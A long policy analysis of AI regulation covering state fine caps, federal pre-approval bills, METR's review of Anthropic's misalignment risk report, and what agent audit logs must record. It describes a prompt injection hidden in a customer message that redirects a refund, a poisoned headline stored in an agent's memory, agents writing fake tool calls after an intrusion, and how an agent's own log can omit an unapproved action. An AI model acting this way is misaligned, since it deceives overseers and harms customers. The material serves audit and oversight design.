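Tamarack would gain $100 million by releasing its dangerous model without fixing it. At the rates of inspection and detection used earlier, officials would catch it 16% of the time. California caps the fine for a single violation at $1 million, so the expected fine is at most $160,000. Even if Tamarack were certain to pay the full $1 million, the fine would equal only 1% of its gain.

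Prosecutors might count six violations in the same conduct: the false figure in the published report, the breach of Tamarack's own limit, and the same false figure in four quarterly summaries. The table applies the maximum fine to each and assumes that the higher cap in New York and Illinois applies from the second violation. The last row uses the caps of $10 million and $30 million in New York's original bill, which the technology trade group CCIA criticised as much heavier than California's.

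| Law | Maximum fines for six violations | Expected fines if officials catch 16% of offenders |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $6 million | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | $16 million | $2.6 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | $16 million | $2.6 million |
| All three together | $38 million | $6.1 million |
| New York's original bill | $160 million | $25.6 million |

The release would remain profitable in every row. Better audits could not change this under the current laws, because Tamarack would pay at most $38 million even if all three states caught it every time. Under New York's original caps, fines would have deterred the release if the chance of getting caught were above 62.5%.

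SB 1047's main penalty for a first violation was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for a later one. If that computing power had cost Tamarack $500 million, the first fine could have reached $50 million, which is still less than the gain from the release. The penalty applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. But the Attorney General could also have asked a court to stop the conduct, which might have removed the gain.

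Unlike the EU's limit, the state caps on fines don't rise with a company's turnover, but they may be high enough to deter violations that earn the company very little. A developer saves almost nothing by filing an incident report four days late, so the risk of a $1 million fine is a good reason to file on time. But the caps are too low to affect decisions about whether to release a valuable model.

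Low fines also give a company little reason to tamper with records. Forging its transcripts would cut Tamarack's expected fine for one California violation from $160,000 to $40,000, but the forgery would cost $5 million. If Tamarack forged them anyway, it would probably do so to avoid lawsuits, lost customers or action by another government.

Those other consequences may deter a developer more than the fines do. SB 53 leaves existing legal remedies in place, and a false published statement gives prosecutors and customers something specific to challenge in court. An Illinois audit report could do the same. The strength of this deterrent depends on whether anyone discovers that the statement is false.

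### Trust but verify

Supporters of SB 53 see it mainly as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), argues that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. The approach comes from the report by Bommasani and colleagues that Newsom commissioned after his veto.

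The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Under SB 53, a developer can update its framework whenever it needs to, but must publish any material change within 30 days and explain the reason.

This is a good argument for letting developers write the first version of the rules, but a weaker one for making them the main judges of their own compliance. SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, because it doesn't require officials to inspect developers or auditors to read their files. The Assembly committee's analysis called California's lack of any independent auditing requirement for AI a gap that was "becoming more significant".

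The law relies instead on people inside the company. It protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on any investigation. The Tamarack tester who saw 18 failures could use either route, but a regulator can't decide when or whether an employee comes forward.

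Ziosi and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They call SB 53 a first step and say California needs more capacity to evaluate models, better reporting of serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that could automate AI research. SB 53 does make checking easier by requiring each developer to publish its commitments in advance. An auditor or a court can compare Tamarack's conduct with its limit of four, which they couldn't do if the limit were secret or Tamarack could quietly change it.

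Newsom moved towards mandatory checks on 18 September 2026, when he ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require outside evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of their safety frameworks and wider incident reporting. He also revived the idea of an emergency "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

The agencies' report in November went further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that the state set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Its recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations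 into law, and federal legislation could override them.

The testing requirement would give California pre-approval by private examiners only if developers had to pass an independent test before release. If they only had to take the test, they could still release a model that failed. Either way, an evaluator checking past results would need the original test records. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep those records, but SB 53 does not.

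## United States federal proposals to review AI models before release

No US federal law generally requires AI developers to get permission before releasing a model. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give federal officials influence over model releases, and some would override the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Most of the proposals would not require prior approval, because a developer could release its model unless officials acted to stop it.

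### The argument for requiring permission

The argument for pre-approval has four premises: some harms can't be undone, developers know more about their models than regulators do, competition puts a developer that delays at a disadvantage, and tests before release can reveal the danger. If all four are true, a penalty after release comes too late and the developer has reasons not to wait, so the government should examine the test results before the model is released.

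Irreversible harm is easiest to show for published weights, such as those of Meta's LLaMa. A pathogen made with a model's help would also keep spreading after the developer withdrew the model. But a developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Refusing to approve a model's release can also do lasting harm, for instance by denying a tool that finds software flaws to the people who defend hospitals against hackers.

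A check at release also misses anything that goes wrong earlier. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, note that a drug that never reaches the market mostly sits on a shelf, and few people would want to steal it. An unreleased model is a much more attractive target for theft, so the requirement may have to cover large training runs as well as releases.

Developers know more about their products than regulators do. This supports pre-approval, because an applicant has to share what it knows before it can earn anything from the product. Regulators usually set stricter standards than a company would set for itself, so companies run more tests. A company that expects to submit its next product to the same officials also has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

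The developer still chooses what to put in the file, and officials who know less than it does may not notice what is missing. Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, and they found no similar degree of oversight for frontier AI. According to Shavell's analysis of liability, a company's better knowledge can be a reason not to set rules in advance.

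Competition can make a developer skip tests it would prefer to run. Suppose three more months of testing would save a developer called Tamarack an expected $100 million in accident costs. If Tamarack waits alone, it loses $200 million of business to its rivals, so it releases the model now. If every developer has to wait, Tamarack loses only $50 million, so the extra testing is worth the cost.

The rule helps only if it binds the rivals that matter, and an American law might not bind a foreign developer. Companies may also benefit from being careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes how recruits chose the company for its responsible practices and how other companies then took more interest in those practices (Amodei, 2026). He gives no figures for this effect, and he doesn't seem to think it is enough, since he also calls for legislation.

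Tests are better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. Tamarack's 18 failures in 200 attempts are clear evidence that its model is dangerous. If Tamarack retrained the model and the new version gave no usable help in 200 attempts, officials still couldn't confidently rule out that it would help 1.5% of the time, because a model with that rate would produce the same result in about one test out of 20. At that rate, about 1,500 of every 100,000 similar attempts by real users would succeed.

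A model may also behave better during a test than in use, and testers can look only for dangers they have thought of. So although pre-approval could stop Tamarack's first version, approval of the second would not prove that it was safe.

### Where drug-style approval fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell ask whether the conditions that let compulsory testing and an official veto work for drugs also hold for frontier AI.

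An AI model is harder to define as a product than a drug. An approved pill has the same ingredients in every bottle, but a developer or its customers can retrain a model on new data or connect it to software that lets it do more. Requiring a new approval for every change would give the regulator a constant stream of applications, while requiring none could leave people using something quite different from the model that officials examined. Evidence is also harder to combine. Researchers can pool the experiences of thousands of patients who took the same drug, but they may learn little about one version of a model from an incident with another.

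Drug regulators usually know what kinds of harm to look for. They have decades of data on liver damage, for example, and can estimate how likely a new drug is to cause it. With AI, officials may be able to name a danger but not estimate its probability, and there may be other dangers that no one has foreseen. Carpenter and Ezell compare tests of AI models to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

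Most drugs mainly endanger the people who take them, but an AI model used to cause a cyberattack or an epidemic can harm people who have never used it, including those in countries that refused to approve it. Similar rules across countries therefore matter more for AI than for drugs. If one country is lenient, developers may move their laboratories and data centres there.

Officials also have to notice that a model exists. This is easier while frontier training requires huge data centres, whose operators can see large training runs, and while only a few companies can afford it. On this point, conditions look fairly good for an approval system. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models, far fewer companies than the FDA has to supervise. Cheaper training methods would allow more companies to build such models.

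Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval might not yet exist, though they don't consider it impossible. They think the greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They suggest that governments start with lighter duties, such as registration and incident reporting, and use what they learn to define the product and improve the tests. American drug regulation developed in a similar order. A 1906 law let federal officials inspect medicines and remove them from the market, and most drugs became subject to review before sale in the 1930s.

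The paper acknowledges that under this plan, the first severe accident might do damage that no later rule could repair. A regulator also cannot safely assume that a company will finish its tests after release. Companies promised to carry out 85 studies on drugs the FDA approved in 2008, but five years later they had completed only 26.

### Who would decide, and what silence would mean

A proposal amounts to pre-approval only if developers cannot release a model until officials approve it. The executive order that President Trump signed in early June 2026 falls far short of that because it made federal review voluntary, so a developer can decline the review and release its model anyway. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wanted the order to go further and require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control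 and AI systems that automate AI research.

A bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Whether this amounts to approval depends on whether a model must also pass the test.

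Senate negotiators were drafting another bill in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators, led by Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. They had not published a text by 14 September.

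In June, Anthropic published its own proposals, which would have developers test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). According to Quartz (2026), repeated violations would bring rising fines tied to a company's global revenue, and state laws would stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as strict. Under Anthropic's draft bill, a court would decide whether to stop a model. Judges are harder for a president to pressure than officials are, but they normally act only when someone brings a case, so a model would presumably be released if no one did.

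Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and pacing frontier development. The plan would let the government block risky training, and it would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already imposes a similar 14-day wait on itself.

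The proposed wait resembles the 60-day rule in the 1938 drug law. The wait gives evaluators time to examine the model, but work continues if they find no problems or the government does not act. Unlike a review at release, the wait applies to a model's use inside the company.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, combines regular outside assessments with a power to issue emergency orders. The table compares the main proposals.

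| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | The developer | Whatever it agrees to share | The developer can release the model |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The Department of Energy runs the tests | Government tests | An untested model stays off the market |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Mainly reports by licensed verifiers | The model stays available, and any emergency order lapses |
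| Senate draft | The government, with a challenge in federal court | Tests, but negotiators disagree about who runs them | Not settled |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court | The developer's tests for catastrophic risks | The model presumably stays available |
| Amodei's November principles | The government, for risky training | Risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators | Work presumably continues after the wait |

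### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill applies its strictest rules to "very large" developers, which have had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

The U.S. House *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require each company it covers to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. At least every six months, it would assess the company's safety practices, including its internal use of unreleased models.

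The verifier would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't ask for changes before officials saw it. The report would also have to describe any limits on the verifier's access. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, so a company that had forged its test transcripts would risk being caught.

The company would still choose its verifier and presumably pay it, as industrial plants in Gujarat paid their auditors. The bill tries to offset this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had cleared turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the company had ignored the verifier's warning. But the bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the main risk for a careless verifier would be losing its licence.

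Verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Without an agreed way to measure either, two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Suppose Tamarack is large enough for these rules and releases its model on 1 March. On 10 March its verifier counts the transcripts, finds the 18 failures and concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Exceeding Tamarack's own limit of four would not by itself justify that conclusion, because the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

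The verifier would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue a provisional order on 13 March suspending the model. The Secretary would normally have to give Tamarack notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this in an emergency. Tamarack could request a hearing within ten days. The Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of receiving the request and show adequate evidence for the order.

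The provisional order would lapse by 27 April. If the Secretary made a final order with written reasons on 20 April, it would last until 19 July. Suspending the model for longer would require a new finding based on the facts at the time. Officials would therefore have to keep justifying the suspension, whereas under pre-approval they can keep a model off the market by doing nothing.

The bill would not have required Tamarack to wait for the verifier before 1 March. A verifier with continuous access might have found the failures during testing, and the Secretary could have issued an order then, because the Secretary's power covers development and internal use as well as release. But if the verifier had been busy with another part of the company, Tamarack could lawfully have released the model before the verifier found the failures.

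One clause bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee. This is a filing duty that resembles a licence, but nobody has to approve the statement, which covers matters such as ownership and contact details. Breaching the duty carries a fine of $10,000 a day.

The bill would restore part of the retention clause that California dropped. Developers and verifiers would have to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years. The requirement would cover Tamarack's transcripts if the verifier had relied on them. If the verifier had read only the summary with the false 3, the company might still be free to delete the transcripts.

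The fines would be much heavier than those in the state laws. A knowingly false statement in a published model report could bring a fine of up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. If Tamarack's false report stayed online for 14 months and a court treated that as one continuing violation, the maximum fine would be about $425 million. Tamarack would gain $100 million from the release, so the fine would deter it only if the chance of getting caught were above about 24%, which is higher than the earlier rate of 16%. Defying an emergency order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison.

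In return for this federal oversight, the bill would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this clause. A federal compliance audit would replace the audits Illinois recently created, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce some of the rules.

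### Delay, favouritism and incumbents

Opponents of federal review object that it would delay useful models, let politicians favour some companies over others, and protect the companies that are already ahead. Carpenter and Ezell also describe a libertarian view that self-regulation, intellectual property law, duties of care and lawsuits could handle the risks without approval. They reply that approval can exist alongside these measures, as it does in other fields.

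Delay matters more for AI than for most drugs because models become outdated quickly. If Tamarack released a new model every four months and each review took six months, a successor would be ready before officials had finished reviewing the current one. Officials would either approve models that few people still wanted or skip some versions. However, much of the cost of drug approval comes from the trials rather than the final decision, and a careful AI developer would run many of the tests required for approval anyway.

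The FRONTIER Act avoids a routine delay by letting the developer release a model first. This is its main advantage over pre-approval, but it also means the Act would protect less well against the release of a dangerous model's weights.

The government's treatment of Anthropic's models in June made the concern about favouritism hard to dismiss. With pre-approval, a president who disliked a company could leave its application unanswered. A power to intervene makes it harder to put pressure on a company, since officials have to issue an order and defend it. But officials can more easily favour a company under this system, because they only have to ignore a verifier's referral.

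Obernolte and Trahan's bill responds to part of this concern. The Secretary would have to tell Congress about each emergency order within three days and publish final orders. These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This might have prevented the June order, though the government could argue that it acted under export law for a different reason.

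The safeguards have gaps. A developer generally could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, so a bad order might cost the company up to 45 days of sales before a judge reviewed it. The Secretary, a political appointee, would have to consult the Under Secretary but could overrule their technical advice.

The third objection is that large companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. OpenAI has endorsed compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI may expect to gain from rules that burden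 its competitors, or it may simply be willing to accept extra costs that its rivals must also pay.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that it exempts smaller companies from the heaviest duties. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin says it covers only the "handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. The spending threshold supports his claim, since a start-up that had spent $500 million on AI would need neither the annual audit nor a licensed verifier.

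This answers Sacks better than it answers people worried about safety. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If a small company found a cheap way to build a model as capable as Tamarack's, no verifier would examine it. The emergency power would not cover it either if training took fewer than 10^26 operations.

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had cleared 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached a full House vote. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the new Democratic majorities to be more willing to legislate, but the White House may resist.

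### What METR could conclude from Anthropic's report

Developers have already let outside reviewers examine some of the evidence that a federal regulator would need. In an August 2026 report on the risks of its models, Anthropic argued that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument in October.

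Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, which they attributed mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

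A regulator could reach opposite decisions based on this review. If officials had to show that a model was dangerous before blocking it, they would have to allow its release. If Anthropic had to prove that the model was safe, officials could refuse permission, because the reviewers accepted the conclusion but did not find the evidence for it adequate. A law on pre-approval therefore has to specify who bears the burden of proof. The reviewers' main reason for reassurance would also weaken as models became more capable, so an approval based on it should not carry over to the next model.

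The public version of the report left out examples that the reviewers could see. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models, one of the company's main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding the examples, but a regulator would need to see them, as the FRONTIER Act's verifiers could.

METR had wider access for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and saw a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

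The public cannot check much of that work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made these redactions and describe the gaps in general terms. Even the reviewers, who saw the material, found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

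Even an unredacted report would have contained Tamarack's false figure of 3, so reviewers also need the records behind a report. Likewise, a reviewer can check a company's account of what its AI agents did during an incident only if the company's systems recorded the agents' actions at the time.

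## What an AI agent's log must record

A company can test an AI agent for months before release and still not know what it will do in use, because the agent chooses its own steps. An agent that has 20 tools and takes ten steps can call the tools in about 10 trillion sequences, and each call can contain a different amount, address or file name. New tools also keep appearing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 177,436 tools created for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Agents increasingly find and combine tools as they work, so an agent may use one that did not exist when its developer tested it.

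Financial firms have long tested trading software before using it, but Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* why those tests reveal less about an agent. Ordinary software follows written logic, its current state is held in the firm's own books, and a tested version responds the same way to the same inputs until the firm replaces it. An agent built on a language model may act differently on identical inputs. It also keeps a memory that shapes later decisions, and the vendor can update the model, so the version in use may not be the one the firm tested.

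Officials who want to know what an agent did therefore have to rely mainly on its event log. Ren and colleagues suggest that a reviewer should be able to reconstruct a single decision from the log alone, including the agent's inputs, tool calls and output, and anything a person did to intervene.

### One refund, entry by entry

Suppose an online shop, Pellworth, uses an agent built on Tamarack's model to handle complaints. A manager tells it to refund a customer if her lamp arrived broken. The agent reads her message, which says the lamp was broken when it arrived, and calls a payment tool to return €180. The tool holds any refund above €100 until a person approves it, so the agent asks a supervisor. The supervisor approves the refund, the payment goes through, and the agent emails the customer.

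The harness is the software that runs the agent and passes messages between the model and its tools. Pellworth also has a mail server and an approval server, and an outside company provides the payment service. A good set of records would look like this.

| Time | Event | What the entry records | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | The task begins | The manager's name and exact instruction; the versions of the agent, the model and the refund policy | Harness |
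| 09:00:04 | The agent reads the message | Sender, time of arrival and text | Mail server on arrival; harness on reading |
| 09:00:09 | The agent calls the payment tool | Order 4471, €180, card ending 2210; result: held for approval | Harness and payment service |
| 09:00:10 | The agent asks for approval | The order, amount and card that the supervisor sees | Approval server |
| 09:06:31 | The supervisor approves | The supervisor's name; the order, amount and card approved | Approval server |
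| 09:06:33 | The payment goes through | Order 4471, €180, card ending 2210, transaction number; result: paid | Payment service |
| 09:06:40 | The agent sends the email | Recipient and text; result: delivered | Harness and mail server |

Each entry should also carry the same task number, so that a reviewer can match the payment service's record to the supervisor's approval.

The order, amount and card are the tool's parameters, and they matter as much as the tool's name. Suppose the customer's message contained a hidden sentence telling any AI system to send the refund to a different card. If the log recorded only "refund requested, approved, paid", a reviewer couldn't tell that anything had gone wrong. If it also recorded the parameters, the reviewer could see that the supervisor approved a payment to the card ending 2210 but the money went to another card, and could then find the reason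 in the text of the message.

Recording the model version also takes care, because the model a company requests can differ from the one that answers if a vendor sends requests to a newer version. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format for agents that write software, with separate fields for the requested model and the model that answered. The format requires the name of an accountable person and the result of the work, but it leaves both model fields optional because the harness may not have that information. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells tools for managing software, so they have a commercial interest in such records.

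Agents can also hand work to other agents. If Pellworth's agent had asked a second agent to write the email, the log would have to connect the two. Surapani and colleagues describe a chain of authority that runs from the user to the company that operates the agent, then to the main agent, any sub-agents and finally the tool. They argue that someone should be able to trace each tool call back through this chain to a person who had the authority to ask for it. A valid password shows only that the agent could make the payment, not that anyone had asked it to.

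### What the law and the draft standards require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The provider (under Article 19) and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system (under Article 26(6)), must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties start with the rest of the high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest.

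Six months is short compared with the ten years for the technical file. Suppose an employer uses Larkfield's software to reject an applicant in January 2028, and she sues in September. By then the employer may have lawfully deleted the log of how the software ranked her, while Larkfield must keep the software's design documents until 2038.

Pellworth's agent probably falls outside all three articles, because paying refunds isn't on the list of sensitive uses. Most agents that write code, book travel or do research for an AI developer aren't covered either. The same underlying software could be covered if an employer used it to rank job applicants.

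The Act also gives little detail about what a log should contain. Article 12 lists required contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider must work out which events are relevant.

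Technical standards are supposed to fill this gap, but they were unfinished in September 2026, when Zhao (2026) reviewed them in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. An international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft in August, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, had a working draft on the identity and permissions of AI agents. The draft's seven minimum fields for an audit record include the action an agent requested but not parameters such as the recipient, so a log could meet the minimum and still not show which card Pellworth had paid.

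NIST, the American government's standards institute, has so far drafted guidance on related subjects. Its July 2026 draft on AI documentation covers data sets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. An approval step like Pellworth's is part of the system, not the model, so the draft has no field for it. A second draft, from August, covers how to evaluate AI systems. Zhao commented on both drafts, asking among other things that developers document what determines whether a model's proposed action takes effect.

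Experts have agreed more easily on the general aim of logging than on which fields a log should contain. At a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, researchers, officials and AI companies discussed how to manage the risks of agents. The resulting report, which is not binding, lists auditability among ten principles. This means that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, during its work and afterwards. Developers should log the agent's inputs, tool calls, parameters and results, along with its reasoning, including plans it rejected. The organisation using the agent should protect the logs and set up alerts. If several agents work together, whoever runs the system that coordinates them should keep their records consistent.

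### A second record that the agent does not write

Even a log with every field in the table could be false or incomplete. The harness writes most of an agent's log, and usually no other system records the same events. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found that the harness was the log's only writer in every one.

Dai and colleagues also found that harnesses lose records without anyone tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three together, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, then saved a log that contained neither the reply nor the rejection. To someone reading the log, the run would have looked orderly and complete. For this or a similar reason, SWE-agent left out tool calls in 19 of its 28 runs in one set of tests. Most of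 the other harnesses did much better. Of 365 unaltered records from all the tests, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

Zhao starts from the claims that companies make about their agents, such as "a person approves every refund above €100". An auditor can check a claim like this only if four things are fixed in advance:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and period covered
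- the records needed, who writes them, and whether the auditor can get them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

Pellworth's claim would become something like "for every refund above €100 that the agent made in March, the approval server holds a supervisor's earlier approval of the same order, amount and card". The auditor can then reach one of three verdicts.

| What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
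| The payment service lists 41 refunds by the agent, and each has a matching approval | Supported, if the agent can't pay a refund any other way |
| The payment service lists 41 refunds, and the approval server, whose records for the period are complete, holds approvals for only 40 | Contradicted |
| The same, but the approval server lost an hour of its records | Undecidable |
| The agent's log lists 41 approved refunds, and there is no other record | Undecidable |

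The last row matters most to a regulator. Zhao proves it by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent made 41 refunds, all with approval. In the other, it made the same 41 and one more without approval, which it left out of its log. An auditor who reads only that log sees the same entries in both cases, so any rule that accepts the claim in the first history must also accept it in the second, where it is false. Reading the log more carefully or adding a digital signature wouldn't help, because the log contains no trace of the missing refund.

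Zhao uses this argument to derive three conditions for confirming a claim about an agent. An independent record must cover every relevant action. The approval must also come from an independent record, and it must name the particular order, amount and card. An "approved" message in the agent's chat window is only the agent's account of what a person did. Finally, the auditor must check separately that the log is complete and that nobody has changed it.

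An auditor can disprove the claim that every refund was approved by finding one unapproved refund, provided the approval server's records are complete. Confirming the claim is much harder, because the auditor has to rule out an unapproved refund anywhere.

These are logical results about an idealised case, and Zhao did not test the method on a real agent. Dai and colleagues tested the central point experimentally. They took logs from five harnesses working on 14 coding tasks and made copies, each with one item removed, changed or invented. Then they asked AI models and people to identify the altered logs.

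| Who checked the logs | Altered logs identified | Honest logs wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human readers, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but largely because it flagged so many logs as altered. A regulator that relied on it would have accused two of every five honest companies.

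The researchers' test environment had also kept its own ledger of what passed between each harness and its model. Software compared the ledger with the log and looked for events that appeared in only one of them. In a set of runs for which the team had fixed every rule in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The improvement came from the systematic comparison, because giving AI models the ledger along with the log did not make them any better at working out what had gone wrong in a run.

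A second record may already exist for a business like Pellworth. The payment company has its own list of refunds and no reason to hide any of them. A clearing house could have exposed Madoff's invented trades in the same way. The company that supplies the model may also keep a copy of every request, and in the *Hearsay* experiment such a copy matched the ledger exactly.

A frontier developer's internal agents are harder to check, because the developer may run the agent, the model and the computers they work on. Zhao accepts a record written by another team, as long as the team running the agent can't alter it. That may satisfy a company's own auditor, but a regulator that suspects the whole company would want records from outside it, such as logs kept by the websites an agent visited.

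An agent can also write text that looks like a record of a tool call. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an independent review of the incident found fake tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, according to Kainan and Hershman. Only the tool's own record can show which calls in such a transcript were real.

Zhao's third verdict also bears on how the law should treat missing records. If Pellworth loses an hour of approvals, Zhao would have the auditor report the claim as undecidable, because an approval may have existed, and report the lost records as a separate failure. A court drawing an adverse inference would go further and count the gap against Pellworth. The two are compatible, because an auditor can report that evidence is missing while the law makes the company responsible for that evidence bear the consequences. Naming each required record and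 its writer in advance makes this fairer, since the company then knows exactly which records it must keep.

### Keeping prompts and memory

Ren and colleagues give an invented example of why an agent's memory belongs in the record. On day 1, a trading agent reads an altered headline reporting that analysts have upgraded the chip-maker Nvidia, and it stores the belief that the company's prospects are good. The agent orders 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5. By day 9 the position has lost money, and the firm begins a review. From the orders alone, reviewers would see two ordinary purchases. If the firm has also recorded when the agent wrote each belief to memory and which decisions later used it, they can trace both purchases to the false headline and look for others.

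In the same example, the broker's statement shows 2,800 shares, but the agent's memory shows 3,000. Logging that memory more thoroughly would only preserve the wrong number, so the firm still needs the broker's record.

The log must also record prompts, the instructions an agent receives. Without the manager's exact words, Pellworth couldn't tell whether an agent had ignored its instructions or followed bad ones. The first is a problem with Tamarack's model and the second with Pellworth's manager, so the prompt can show who is responsible.

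Even a more detailed log may not explain what happened. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failed tasks involving several agents, where the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Their survey also found no study of trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct one decision.

Keeping all this creates a risk for the people whose data the agent handles. Pellworth's log contains the customer's name, part of her card number and whatever she wrote. A complaint about a medical device could reveal an illness. Parameters can include passwords, and a thief who stole the log would get everything the agent had seen, gathered from many places into one. A law that required companies to keep full logs for years would create thousands of these logs.

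A company can reduce the risk by keeping less data. Zhao recommends that the independent record hold only the fields needed for the verdict, with limits on who can read it and for how long. For example, an auditor checking that a supervisor approved each refund needs the order, amount, card, approver and times, but not the customer's message.

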